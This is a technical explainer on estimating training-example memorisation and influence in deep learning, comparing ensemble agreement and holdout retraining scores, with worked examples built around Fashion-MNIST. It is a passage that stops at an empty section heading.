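# Ensemble agreement and holdout retraining as estimators of example memorisation and influence in deep learning

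## What it means for a model to rely on one training example

Training data attribution is the study of how a machine-learning model's behaviour depends on particular examples in its training data. Its basic quantity is the removal effect, which is the change in a model's loss or accuracy on some example when a researcher leaves out one training example and repeats the training. A large change means that the model relies on the omitted example, while a negligible one means that the rest of the data is enough to produce much the same result. Measuring this effect directly for every example in a large dataset takes far too much computing, so researchers look for substitutes. *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* (Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot, 2019) proposes five scores for how well a dataset represents each of its examples. Two of them, ensemble agreement and holdout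 retraining, take little computing because neither requires a separate retraining for each example. Ensemble agreement compares the outputs of several models trained on different parts of the data, and holdout retraining measures how much one model's output changes after further training on other data.

### A shirt that looks like a dress

*Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) introduced a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures, each 28 by 28 pixels, of clothes, shoes and bags from the catalogue of the online retailer Zalando. Each picture has one of ten labels, such as "T-shirt/top", "dress", "shirt" or "sneaker". Zalando's fashion experts assigned the labels by hand, and a separate team reviewed them. The training set holds 60,000 of the pictures, 6,000 per label, and the other 10,000 form a test set for checking what a network has learned.

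Carlini and colleagues single out a picture labelled "shirt" that looks like a dress. Their models still classified it with high confidence, seemingly because they had memorised it.

Given this picture, a network produces ten probabilities, one per label, which add up to 1. The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the recorded label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability on that label. If the network gives "shirt" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if it gives 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Training starts from random weights (the network's adjustable numbers), takes a small batch of pictures, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the loss on that batch, and repeats this thousands of times. A random seed fixes the chance elements, mainly the starting weights and the order of the batches, so a new seed gives a different network from the same pictures.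 Fine-tuning continues training from already trained weights, usually on other data and in smaller steps. If someone fine-tunes a clothing network on pictures that do not include the odd shirt, its probability of "shirt" for that picture may fall, because training on the new data does little to keep it high.

### The memorisation score and influence

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave what seems to be the first formal definition of memorising a label. Write $S$ for the training set, $(x_i, y_i)$ for a picture and its label, and $S^{\setminus i}$ for the training set without that pair. Let $P_S(x \to y)$ be the probability, over repeated training runs on $S$, that the network assigns label $y$ to picture $x$. The memorisation score is

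$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = P_S(x_i \to y_i) - P_{S^{\setminus i}}(x_i \to y_i).$$

The memorisation score is the probability that the network gets the example right after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. Suppose that 98 of 100 networks trained with the odd picture label it a shirt, and 12 of 100 trained without it do. The score is then 0.98 − 0.12 = 0.86. For a plain pair of trousers, both probabilities would be close to 1, so the score would be close to 0. Feldman counts a label as memorised when the score passes a fixed level such as 0.5.

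On average over possible datasets, the mean memorisation score equals the gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data. A network with 100% accuracy on its training images and 90% on new ones therefore has a mean score of around 0.1. That mean could come from a tenth of the training images having scores near 1, or from all of them having low scores.

Influence widens the definition to predictions about other pictures. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define the influence of training example $i$ on any chosen example $z = (x, y)$ as

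$$\mathrm{infl}(i, z) = P_S(x \to y) - P_{S^{\setminus i}}(x \to y).$$

When $z = (x_i, y_i)$, the formula gives the memorisation score. Memorisation is therefore self-influence, the influence of a training example on the model's prediction for that same example. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, uses this as its formal definition. When $z$ is a different training example, some writers, including Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026), use the term cross-influence.

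Many researchers measure the removal effect in loss instead of accuracy. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) writes it as the loss on $z$ after removal minus the loss before. This reverses the order of subtraction used for accuracy because loss rises when predictions get worse, so a positive number still means the example helped. Loss can also change when accuracy does not. If removal lowers the probability of the right label from 0.95 to 0.6, the prediction stays correct, but the loss rises from 0.05 to 0.51.

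### Why one retrained model settles little

The probabilities in both formulas are taken over the randomness of training. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, and the effect of removing an example as a change in that distribution. Retraining once gives a single draw. In the made-up figures above, 12 in 100 networks trained without the odd picture would still call it a shirt, and a researcher who got one of those would wrongly conclude that the example did not matter.

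Nguyen and colleagues measured this noise by training small networks on 150 handwritten digits and on 500 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of images of ten kinds of object and animal. They did ten training runs with and without each training example, and used the last five saved versions of the network from each run. They then tested whether the average change in loss on each test image differed from zero. The p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least that large if removing the example had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. When the starting weights varied between runs, the average p-value was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for the photographs. When all runs shared the same starting weights and differed only in batch order, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.49, so the starting weights were the greater source of noise.

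These averages overstate the problem for memorisation, because they cover every pairing of a training image with a test image, and most such pairs presumably have little to do with each other. The effect of an unusual training image on the model's prediction for that same image should be much easier to detect, and Nguyen and colleagues found steady effects in a minority of the ordinary pairs too. Influence on other examples is still hard to detect. Carlini and colleagues trained many networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, leaving out one image each time, and found no statistically significant change in the prediction for any individual test image.

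The usual remedy, according to *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026), is to retrain about five or more times on the same data and average the outputs. But five runs give only a rough estimate of the memorisation score. If a network gets an example right half the time, the proportion over five runs has a standard error of 0.22, which is enough to make a score of 0.3 hard to distinguish from zero.

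An average over training runs can also conceal how much the results vary between them. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, imagine two suspect training examples. Removing the first raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points every time, and removing the second raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. The mean effect is the same, but a team that retrains once should delete the first, while a team that trains many models and keeps the best would gain more from deleting the second. In a small curve-fitting task described by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, removing a certain data point barely moved the average prediction but made predictions vary far more from run to run. The memorisation score largely avoids this problem because it treats each prediction as right or wrong, and the probability of a yes-or-no outcome determines both its mean and its spread. When the effect of removal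 is measured in loss, the mean does not determine the spread.

### Atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled examples

Carlini and colleagues place the dress-like shirt in a group they call "memorized exceptions", together with shirts that resemble shorts, T-shirts or pullovers. They expect the group to contain a mix of stray, wrongly labelled and inherently ambiguous pictures. Anyone who wants to act on a score needs to know why the picture looks odd.

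An atypical example has the correct label but few similar examples in the training set. The odd shirt would be one if it were a real shirt with an unusually long cut. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) distinguishes atypical examples from outliers. An atypical example has a small but positive probability under the process that generates the data, whereas an outlier, such as a photograph of a dog among handwritten digits, comes from a different process. The practical advice is therefore to filter out outliers but keep atypical examples and perhaps collect more of them.

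An ambiguous example supports more than one label. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) describes low-resolution CIFAR-10 photographs in which people can reasonably see several classes. Ambiguity can be common. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), one network classified 104 of the 1,000 shirts in the Fashion-MNIST test set as T-shirts, 52 as pullovers and 38 as coats. Images that are ambiguous to people are not always ambiguous to models. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026), eight models gave conflicting predictions on only 21.6% of the images that had divided human annotators in a version of CIFAR-10 and 53.5% of those in FER+.

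A mislabelled example has a wrong recorded label, like Triantafillou and colleagues' example of a cat labelled "chair". Real errors tend to be between classes that look alike. Seedat and colleagues note that an annotator is more likely to call a car a truck than a dog. Fashion-MNIST appears to contain errors of this sort despite two rounds of checking. *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets* (2019) lists questionable training pictures by number, and at least nine of them are labelled "shirt" with "dress" as the suggested correction. Other suggestions on the list have a question mark, which is reasonable because the pictures are so small. *Overhead MNIST* (2021) reports that people who labelled 1,000 random Fashion-MNIST pictures found seven especially hard, including some that showed a shirt and trousers together.

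All these kinds of example can have a high memorisation score. Deep networks usually fit nearly all of their training labels, so the first probability in the formula is near 1. If the rest of the data does not predict an example's label, the second probability is low and the difference is large. A network can fit such a label only by memorising it. Feldman and Zhang found atypical, highly ambiguous and mislabelled examples among those with scores near 1.

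Feldman argues that a training procedure has to fit such labels to reach the best accuracy. Suppose that each class consists of many subpopulations (long shirts, striped shirts, shirts on a hanger), a few of them common and many rare. A dataset of $n$ examples will then contain many subpopulations with only one example each. Learning the label of such a singleton improves predictions on future members of its subpopulation if that subpopulation makes up roughly $1/n$ of all data, but gains almost nothing if it is far rarer. One example isn't enough to tell which case holds, so a procedure can't get the gains without also memorising the singletons that don't help. Feldman calculates the effect for 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the examples are then singletons, and a procedure that fails to fit them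 has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate, which is around 15% with ten equally common classes.

The argument assumes an idealised model in which the labels of many points are hard to predict from the other examples. It does not apply to a mislabelled picture among many similar, correctly labelled ones. A network can learn the right label from those neighbours, so memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and may do harm. Networks often memorise it anyway, because training pushes them to fit every example.

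So a memorisation score, whether high or low, does not establish whether a label is correct. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) estimated memorisation scores on CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators, around 17 to 18% of them wrong, and some of the wrong labels had low scores. The subtraction gives a wrong label a low score if the network fails to fit the label even when it trains on it, or if it predicts the label without training on that example, because other examples contain the same mistake. If enough dresses in the training set are labelled "shirt", removing one of them changes the network's prediction for it very little.

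### Comparing outputs and comparing rankings

The two scores that take little compute require a measure of how far apart two sets of output probabilities are. Suppose one network gives the odd picture a probability of 0.9 for "shirt" and 0.1 for "dress", and a second network gives 0.5 for each.

- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $p$ to $q$, $\sum_k p_k \ln (p_k / q_k)$, is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, weighted by $p$; here it is 0.37 from the first network to the second, and 0.51 the other way round.
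- The symmetric KL divergence adds the two directions, which gives 0.88 (some writers halve the sum, which leaves every ranking unchanged).
- The Jensen–Shannon divergence takes the midpoint of the two outputs, here 0.7 and 0.3, and averages the KL divergences from each output to it, which gives 0.10.
- Rank correlation, in Spearman's version, measures from −1 to 1 how similarly two scores order the same examples; if two scores put four pictures in the same order except that the top two swap places, it is 0.8.

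The choice of divergence matters when two networks confidently disagree. If one network gives "shirt" 0.999 and another gives it 0.001, the symmetric KL divergence is about 13.8, and it grows without limit as the outputs approach certainty. The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Carlini and colleagues use symmetric KL for holdout retraining and Jensen–Shannon for ensemble agreement.

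Neither divergence uses the recorded label. If ten networks all call the odd picture a dress with full confidence, they agree perfectly, even if Zalando's records label it as something else. The memorisation score depends on that label and on what happens when the example is removed from training. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes from recent attribution research that the target should be kept separate from the approximation used to estimate it. Here the target is the removal effect, and the possible approximations are dispersion across models and drift after further training. Whether either approximates the removal effect well may depend on the kind of example. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022), networks that continued training on new data quickly forgot mislabelled pictures, but the speed of forgetting did little to identify rare ones.

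## Ensemble agreement: scoring an example by how much models differ on it

Carlini and colleagues rank examples by how much the outputs of an ensemble of models differ, because they expect that if a dataset represents an example well, many kinds of model should learn it easily, even models that are far from perfect. Training an ensemble of ten models takes ten runs, compared with 60,000 runs to leave out each Fashion-MNIST training image in turn.

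### The calculation

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train $N$ models that differ in some respect, such as their random seed or training subset.
2. Give the example $x$ to each model and record its output probabilities, $p_1, \dots, p_N$.
3. Compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between every pair of outputs and take the average.
4. Repeat this for every example and sort the examples by their averages.

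In symbols, the score is

$$\mathrm{agr}(x) = \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathrm{JS}(p_i, p_j).$$

Despite the name, a high value means that the models disagree, so the best-represented examples have the lowest values. The double sum pairs each model with itself as well as with the others. These self-pairs add nothing to the sum but count towards $N^2$, so the score for two models is half their divergence. This doesn't affect rankings from a single ensemble, but it makes scores from ensembles of different sizes hard to compare.

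Suppose there are only two labels, "shirt" and "dress". Two models give the odd picture from Fashion-MNIST probabilities of (0.9, 0.1), and a third gives it (0.1, 0.9). The midpoint of the two different outputs is (0.5, 0.5), and the divergence between them is 0.368 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Of the nine ordered pairs, four pair the third model with one of the others, and the other five contribute zero. The score is therefore 4 × 0.368 / 9 = 0.164.

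Carlini and colleagues pair this with a companion score, mean confidence, which averages the highest probability in each model's output:

$$\mathrm{conf}(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_k p_i(k).$$

In the worked example, each model gives its top class a probability of 0.9, so the mean confidence is 0.9, the same as if all three agreed. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018) instead treats the highest probability of the *averaged* output as a measure of total uncertainty. That would be 0.63 here, because averaging the outputs first means that disagreement lowers the highest probability.

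### Undecided models and wrong models

Ensemble agreement, like the divergence it averages, does not use the recorded label, and neither does mean confidence. The table shows the effect of this for three models and a picture whose recorded label is "shirt".

| Probability of "shirt" from each model | Ensemble agreement score | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.164 | 0.90 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
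| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |

Three undecided models get a perfect score for agreement, and so do three models that are all confidently wrong. Mean confidence identifies the undecided models but can't distinguish between the last two rows. *JUCAL* (2026), a method for calibrating ensembles, attributes the uncertainty in the first two rows to different causes. When every member is undecided, the uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. When members are confident but contradict one another, it is epistemic, meaning that it comes from not knowing which model is right, and more data could reduce it. Ensemble agreement reflects only epistemic uncertainty, so it can rank a badly blurred picture as a well-represented example.

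Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, measured how much agreement and correctness differ on individual images. They trained 5,000 pairs of kernel classifiers, which predict from similarity to the training images, on CIFAR-10. The two classifiers in each pair shared no training images. For each test image, they subtracted the probability that two classifiers agree from the probability that a single classifier is correct. The difference averaged only 0.008 over the test set, but its absolute value averaged 0.133. Agreement therefore estimated overall accuracy well but was a poor estimate of accuracy on a given image.

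Agreement can exceed accuracy by much more than accuracy can exceed agreement. If 10% of models get a picture right and the rest all make the same mistake, two randomly chosen models agree 82% of the time. But models that are right with probability $p$ must agree at least $p^2$ of the time, so accuracy can never exceed agreement by more than 0.25. Low agreement therefore guarantees that some models are wrong, but agreement can be high even when most of them are.

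### Relation to mutual information

Researchers who study uncertainty usually measure the epistemic kind by mutual information. It uses entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which is zero for a certain prediction and highest for an even spread. With $\bar p$ as the average of the $N$ outputs,

$$\mathrm{MI}(x) = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i).$$

The first term is the uncertainty of the ensemble as a whole, and the second is the average uncertainty of its members. In the worked example they are 0.657 and 0.325, so the difference is 0.332.

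The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two models' outputs equals the mutual information of an ensemble made of those two models. Ensemble agreement is therefore mutual information computed for each pair and then averaged. Because entropy is concave, this average is never higher than the mutual information of the full ensemble. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) notes that the average pairwise KL divergence is an upper bound on mutual information. For the three models above, the average pairwise Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.164, the mutual information is 0.332 and the average pairwise KL divergence is 0.781.

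When the models' outputs differ only slightly, ensemble agreement is close to half the mutual information, and the two produce nearly the same ranking. The rankings can differ when confident models scatter over several labels. For example, ten fully confident models might split evenly between "shirt" and "dress" on one picture. On a second picture, seven might answer "shirt" and the other three "dress", "coat" and "pullover", one each. Ensemble agreement ranks the first picture as slightly more contested (0.347 against 0.333), but mutual information ranks the second well ahead (0.940 against 0.693).

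Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) compare all three measures in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, and call the ensemble agreement formula "expected pairwise Jensen–Shannon". They describe the KL version, which has no upper limit, as the most sensitive and the most fragile. They say that mutual information comes out too low when members give spread-out but distinct predictions, and that the pairwise Jensen–Shannon form avoids this. The second claim looks doubtful, because the pairwise value is never higher than the mutual information of the same outputs. The pairwise form's real advantage is over the KL version, though it requires computation that grows with the square of the number of models. For the ten or so models in a typical ensemble, that computation is trivial next to training them.

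### What the members differ in

Carlini and colleagues describe their ensembles differently in the main text and the appendix. In the main text, the models vary in capacity (number of weights) and are trained on different subsets of the data. In the appendix, the ensembles for the small datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, are networks of one architecture with different random initialisations. The appendix ensemble for ImageNet (about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes) is 11 pretrained networks of different architectures from a public library. These are different experiments, so the same score means something different in each.

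When the models differ only in their random seed, the score measures how much the prediction depends on randomness in training. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) separates the sources of this randomness by varying the starting weights, the batch order and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) one at a time, with 100 models for each, and then all three together.

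When the models differ in capacity or architecture, the score also reflects whether some designs handle an example better than others. Carlini and colleagues report that their scores give "overall the same results" across architectures. *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (Kwok, Anand and colleagues, 2024) compared several related difficulty scores on CIFAR-10 between two families of network, ResNet and VGG. Difficulty shifted significantly for many individual pictures, and the scores of eight well-chosen pictures were enough to tell the families apart. Both findings can hold, because a ranking of 50,000 pictures can look stable overall while particular pictures change rank a lot. A picture on which the 11 ImageNet networks disagree may therefore be one that a few architectures handle badly, and it need not be rare in the data.

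Of these choices, only varying the training subset gives direct evidence about the effect of removing an example. Some ensemble members then train on the example (in-models) and others do not (out-models). Disagreement between the two groups suggests that the example itself caused the difference.

The number of models in the ensemble also matters. If half of all possible models would call a picture a shirt and half a dress, three models will agree by chance a quarter of the time, and ten models only 0.2% of the time. Kwok and colleagues measured this instability for scores such as average loss during training. When they averaged scores over two separate sets of five runs, the median picture's rank differed between the sets by 3 to 10% of the dataset, or 1,500 to 5,000 places in CIFAR-10. Hard pictures tended to vary more between runs than easy ones.

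### When every member has fitted the example

If all the members trained on the odd shirt, they may all have memorised it. They would then agree that it is a shirt, and the score would wrongly mark it as well represented.

The made-up figures from the definition of the memorisation score (98% "shirt" with the picture in training, 12% without) show how much an ensemble's disagreement score depends on what its members trained on. Suppose the remaining networks all predict "dress" and every network is fully confident. In a large ensemble whose members differ only in seed, every member has trained on the picture, so two members disagree about 4% of the time and the disagreement score is 0.027. If each member instead trains on a random half of the data, about half are in-models and half are out-models. Overall, 55% then predict "shirt", two members disagree almost half the time, and the score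 is 0.343, just short of the maximum for two labels. The removal effect is the same in both cases, but only the second ensemble makes it easy to see. A plain pair of trousers that every network gets right scores zero in both ensembles.

This concern applies to the 2019 experiments, at least as the appendix describes them. Carlini and colleagues remark that on MNIST their models give most images a probability of 0.999 or higher, even mislabelled ones. The divergence between an output of 0.999 and one of 0.9999 for the same label is about 0.0002. A ranking of such images therefore depends on tiny differences in how completely each network has fitted them. Those differences may still carry information, but they are much smaller than the differences between networks that predict different labels. The high agreement also helps to explain the "memorized exceptions", which are well represented according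 to the ensemble scores but badly represented according to other scores.

Including weaker models in the ensemble can partly solve this problem. A small network, or one that stops training early, may fail to fit the odd shirt even after training on it, while larger networks succeed. That would fit the paper's stated aim of finding examples that are easy for more than "nearly perfect" models. The ensemble could instead score only pictures that none of its members trained on, but a test picture was never in the training set, so there is no effect of removing it to estimate.

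### Whether a new seed can replace new training data

Training each ensemble member on different data is awkward because each sees only part of the dataset. Varying only the seed avoids this without extra work, so it would be convenient if varying the seed had the same effect as varying the data.

Nakkiran and Bansal found signs that they sometimes do. They relabelled 40% of the zeros in MNIST as ones and trained 100 kernel classifiers, each on a random sample of 5,000 images with fresh label noise. If the ensemble reflects the noise, about 60% of the classifiers should call a new zero "0" and about 40% "1". Across the test set, the classifiers' answers differed from the true label probabilities by an average of 0.036 in total variation distance (half the summed absolute differences). They also report that neural networks and decision trees can show the same behaviour when only the initialisation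 changes, but they give no figures for this and list it among their open questions.

*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) tested the substitution more thoroughly, training pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) that differed in initialisation, batch order or training data. When the training data differed, the test error was typically 0.9 to 1 times the rate at which the two networks disagreed. When only the initialisation or batch order differed, it was 1 to 1.3 times that rate. So networks that share their training data disagree somewhat less, but the difference is surprisingly small.

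They attribute this to calibration. Let $q_k$ be the fraction of training runs that assign an image to class $k$. Two independent runs disagree about the image with probability $1 - \sum_k q_k^2$. The runs are calibrated if, for every $q$, a class that receives a share $q$ of the runs is correct in a fraction $q$ of such cases. The average error rate of a single run then equals the average of $1 - \sum_k q_k^2$, which is the disagreement rate. Calibration is a condition on groups of images, so the equality can hold for a whole test set and fail badly for a single image, as it did in the kernel experiment.

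Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much of the mutual information is due to seeds and how much is due to data. They imitated new datasets by giving the training examples random weights, then trained models with a full set of seeds on each reweighted dataset. The data part was on average 0.11 times the seed part for CIFAR-10, 0.30 for ImageNet, 0.37 for a set of news articles and 0.66 for 900 photographs of skin lesions. An ordinary ensemble, which varies only the seed, ranked the test points in nearly the same order as the seed part did, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97.

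Data randomness should matter most when data are scarce. The skin-lesion result fits this, but ImageNet does not have the smallest ratio, even though it is by far the largest of the four datasets. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) found that when each model was trained on a new sample, a given patient's predicted risk varied less across models with 5,000 training cases than with 500.

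None of this carries over to training examples, because all of these measurements concern cases outside the training set, which no model has had the chance to memorise. Jain and Bates even chose their random weights so that every network would still see every training example, whereas the classic bootstrap leaves about 37% of them out of each resampled dataset. The small part they attribute to data therefore understates how much the prediction for a picture can change when that picture is left out of training. Changing the seed approximates a new draw of the surrounding data fairly well, but it can't turn a model trained with an example into one trained without it.

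### Disagreement as a score for single examples

Recent work gives moderate support to the original idea that models disagree where the data are sparse. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) compares the estimated data density at each test point with the variance of an ensemble's predicted probabilities there. Disagreement was consistently higher in sparse regions.

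Disagreement is less closely linked to error than an overall correlation may suggest. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) studies ensembles of world models, which predict how a physical scene will change, using a scene with a movable block. For predictions one step ahead, under familiar conditions, disagreement ranked the errors with a correlation of 0.56, which fell to 0.41 after allowing for how far the block had moved. Pooling predictions from different steps made disagreement look like a better predictor of error than it was, because both grow with time, and the number of steps alone predicted error as well. Class could inflate the correlation in the same way in Fashion-MNIST, where shirts are harder to classify than trousers. A correlation across all ten classes may partly reflect that difference, so checking the ranking within each class is also useful.

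Sampling a model's answers adds another source of noise. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examines difficulty labels, which sort training problems by how often a model solves them. Labels from different training seeds disagreed, but re-evaluating one fixed model with 32 new answers per problem reproduced about 81% of that disagreement. An image classifier doesn't have this problem because it normally returns the same probabilities for the same image every time.

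Model size may be a bigger obstacle. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) describes a collapse of epistemic uncertainty in large models, in which independently trained ensemble members agree more as they get larger. If agreement rises on nearly every example, there is less disagreement to rank examples by.

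## Holdout retraining: scoring an example by how far the model drifts from it

Holdout retraining needs less compute than an ensemble because it takes one trained model and a second, usually shorter, phase of training. Carlini and colleagues reason that a model should make much the same prediction for a well-represented example whether or not that example was in its training data, because other examples support the same prediction.

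### Two phases and one divergence

The method needs a training set and a holdout set, which is a separate set of labelled examples for the same task.

1. Train a network on the training set in the usual way, and record its output probabilities for every training example.
2. Continue training the same weights on the holdout set, with a lower learning rate (smaller weight changes at each step), until the loss stops falling.
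3. Record the outputs for the original training examples again.
4. Compute the symmetric KL divergence between each example's two outputs, and sort the examples by it.

If $p$ is the output before the second phase and $q$ the output after it, the two directions of the KL divergence add up to

$$\mathrm{ret}(x) = \sum_k (p_k - q_k) \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

A high value means that the example is poorly represented. Carlini and colleagues say that the exact choice of distance is unimportant.

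Suppose the network gives the odd Fashion-MNIST picture probabilities of 0.99 for "shirt" and 0.01 for "dress" after the first phase, and 0.60 and 0.40 after the second. The KL divergence is 0.459 from the first output to the second and 1.175 in the other direction, which sum to a score of 1.634. The loss on the label "shirt" rises by 0.501, from 0.010 to 0.511. The network still predicts "shirt", so accuracy does not change.

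Most of that score (1.44 of the 1.63) comes from the probability of "dress", which rose fortyfold. The score therefore depends heavily on how confident the network was at the start. If the probability of "shirt" had fallen from 0.90 to 0.545, the loss would have risen by the same amount, but the score would have been only about 0.7. The score also has no sign, so a picture whose probability of the right label rises from 0.60 to 0.99 during fine-tuning also gets 1.634, even though the prediction improved.

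One run of the second phase scores every training example. Zhao and Triantafillou (2024), in *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning*, used the test set as the holdout set and timed the procedure. It took 69 seconds for a network trained on CIFAR-10, or 16% of the time needed to train that network again, and 209 seconds, or 3%, for a larger network trained on CIFAR-100. Holdout retraining also works on a finished model, whereas many other scores that need little compute require measurements taken during training. Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026), in *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*, applied the same formula to networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, and reported moderate correlations with memorisation scores.

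### Why the second phase does not start afresh

Carlini and colleagues also tried training a second network from scratch on the holdout set, which would never have seen the training examples, but found that the randomness of training made the rankings unstable. A single pair of networks gives no way to separate that noise from the effect of the data. With fine-tuning, both outputs come from the same network, before and after the second phase, so that phase accounts for all of the difference between them.

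This stability comes with a drawback, because a fine-tuned network begins the second phase with everything it learned from the picture of the odd shirt, while a network trained afresh on the holdout set has learned nothing from it. Averaging over many fresh networks would reduce the noise without retaining the picture's influence, but it would take far more computing.

The score is meaningful only for examples that the network trained on in the first phase. To score test images, Carlini and colleagues swapped the two sets, training on the test images and then fine-tuning on the original training set. For Fashion-MNIST, this means 10,000 images in the first phase and 60,000 in the second. A network trained on a sixth of the data has less support for each prediction, and it then sees far more new data. The scores of test and training images are therefore probably not on the same scale, though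 the ranking within each set can still be sensible.

### Forgetting an example and never having learned it

Holdout retraining trains the network on all the training pictures in the first phase and on none of them in the second. The score therefore measures how much the network forgets during later training. Measuring a picture's removal effect would require the predictions of a network that had never trained on that picture.

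The drift and the removal effect can differ a lot. In the made-up example of the odd picture, the probability of "shirt" is 0.98 with the picture in training and 0.12 without it, a removal effect of 0.86. If fine-tuning lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.60, the drift is 0.38. Much of the gap between 0.60 and 0.12 reflects what the weights retain from the first phase.

*SIFU* (2022), a paper on removing one participant's data from a jointly trained model, shows that such a gap can be permanent. It uses the case of linear regression with more features than training examples, where many sets of weights fit the data equally well. The solution then depends on the starting weights, so no amount of fine-tuning without an example produces the model that retraining would give.

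A small example shows why. Suppose a model has three weights, all initially zero, and predicts the weighted sum of three features. Example A has features (1, 0, 0), example B has features (0, 1, 0), and both have a target of 1. Training on both gives weights of (1, 1, 0), while training on A alone from zero gives (1, 0, 0). Removing B from the training set changes the prediction for B from 1 to 0. But if training continues from (1, 1, 0) on A alone, the error is already zero, so the weights don't move. The drift on B is therefore zero, even though its prediction depended entirely on B being in the training set.

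*Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (2024) also concludes, from a separate analysis of linear regression, that fine-tuning on the remaining data fails to remove an example because the earlier weights retain information about it and fine-tuning does little to change that.

Classifiers behave differently in theory if training never stops. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* analyses a linear classifier whose loss, like the usual classification loss, keeps falling slightly as the weights grow. The weights then grow with the logarithm of training time, so the contribution of the second phase eventually far exceeds that of the first. But if the two phases push the weights at similar rates, the second phase needs roughly the square of the first phase's number of steps before its contribution is twice as large. Holdout retraining stops when the loss levels off,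 which normally happens much earlier.

### When drift should match the removal effect

If the second phase of training erased the first, and the holdout set were as large and varied as the training set, the fine-tuned network would resemble an out-model, trained on a fresh sample that did not include the example. Its output would differ from the original network's by about the removal effect, apart from the randomness of a single run. Practical holdout sets depart from this ideal, and the most important factor is whether very similar examples are in the training set, the holdout set or both.

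| Similar examples with the same label | Removal effect | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| In both sets | Small | Small |
| In the training set only | Small | Possibly large |
| In the holdout set only | Large | Small |
| In neither set | Large | Large if the holdout data contradict the label, otherwise possibly small |

A small holdout set often lacks examples similar to a given training example, even when the training set contains several. If four of 60,000 training pictures show a particular cut of shirt, removing one leaves three others to support its label. A holdout set of 10,000 pictures from the same source would contain 0.67 such shirts on average, and none about half the time. When it contains none, the network could drift on all four training pictures, although none of them has a large removal effect.

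The opposite error occurs when the holdout set contains a near-duplicate of a training example. In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) describe 2,064 retinal scans from 820 patients. In a random split by image, roughly 77% of the test images come from a patient who also appears in the training set. If that test set were the holdout, fine-tuning on it would often reinforce the model's prediction for a training scan, because the holdout would contain another scan of the same patient. The drift would then be small even if the training set had no other scan of that patient. Daga and Ramu avoid this by splitting the data by patient.

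**Class balance.** If the holdout set contains few shirts, fine-tuning makes the network less likely to predict "shirt", so its predictions drift on every shirt. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses a whole skill while training on something else. Daga and Ramu cite an experiment by Kline in which a network stopped training on one class of MNIST digits, and its recall of that class then decayed along a power law. Even when classes are balanced, drift differs greatly between them. Carlini and colleagues found that shirts outnumber trousers about 14 to 1 among the Fashion-MNIST training pictures with the most drift. Some of that difference comes from real confusion between shirts and other tops, so it again helps to rank pictures within each class.

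**Learning rate and duration.** A large network fine-tuned with a very low learning rate can learn the new data while barely changing its predictions on the old data. If the rate is very high, the network can forget everything it had learned or fail to train. Between these extremes, longer fine-tuning gives predictions on more examples time to drift, so a ranking is specific to the point at which fine-tuning stopped. Training "until the loss stops falling" may take only a few steps if the network already fits the holdout set well.

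### Timing when the network forgets

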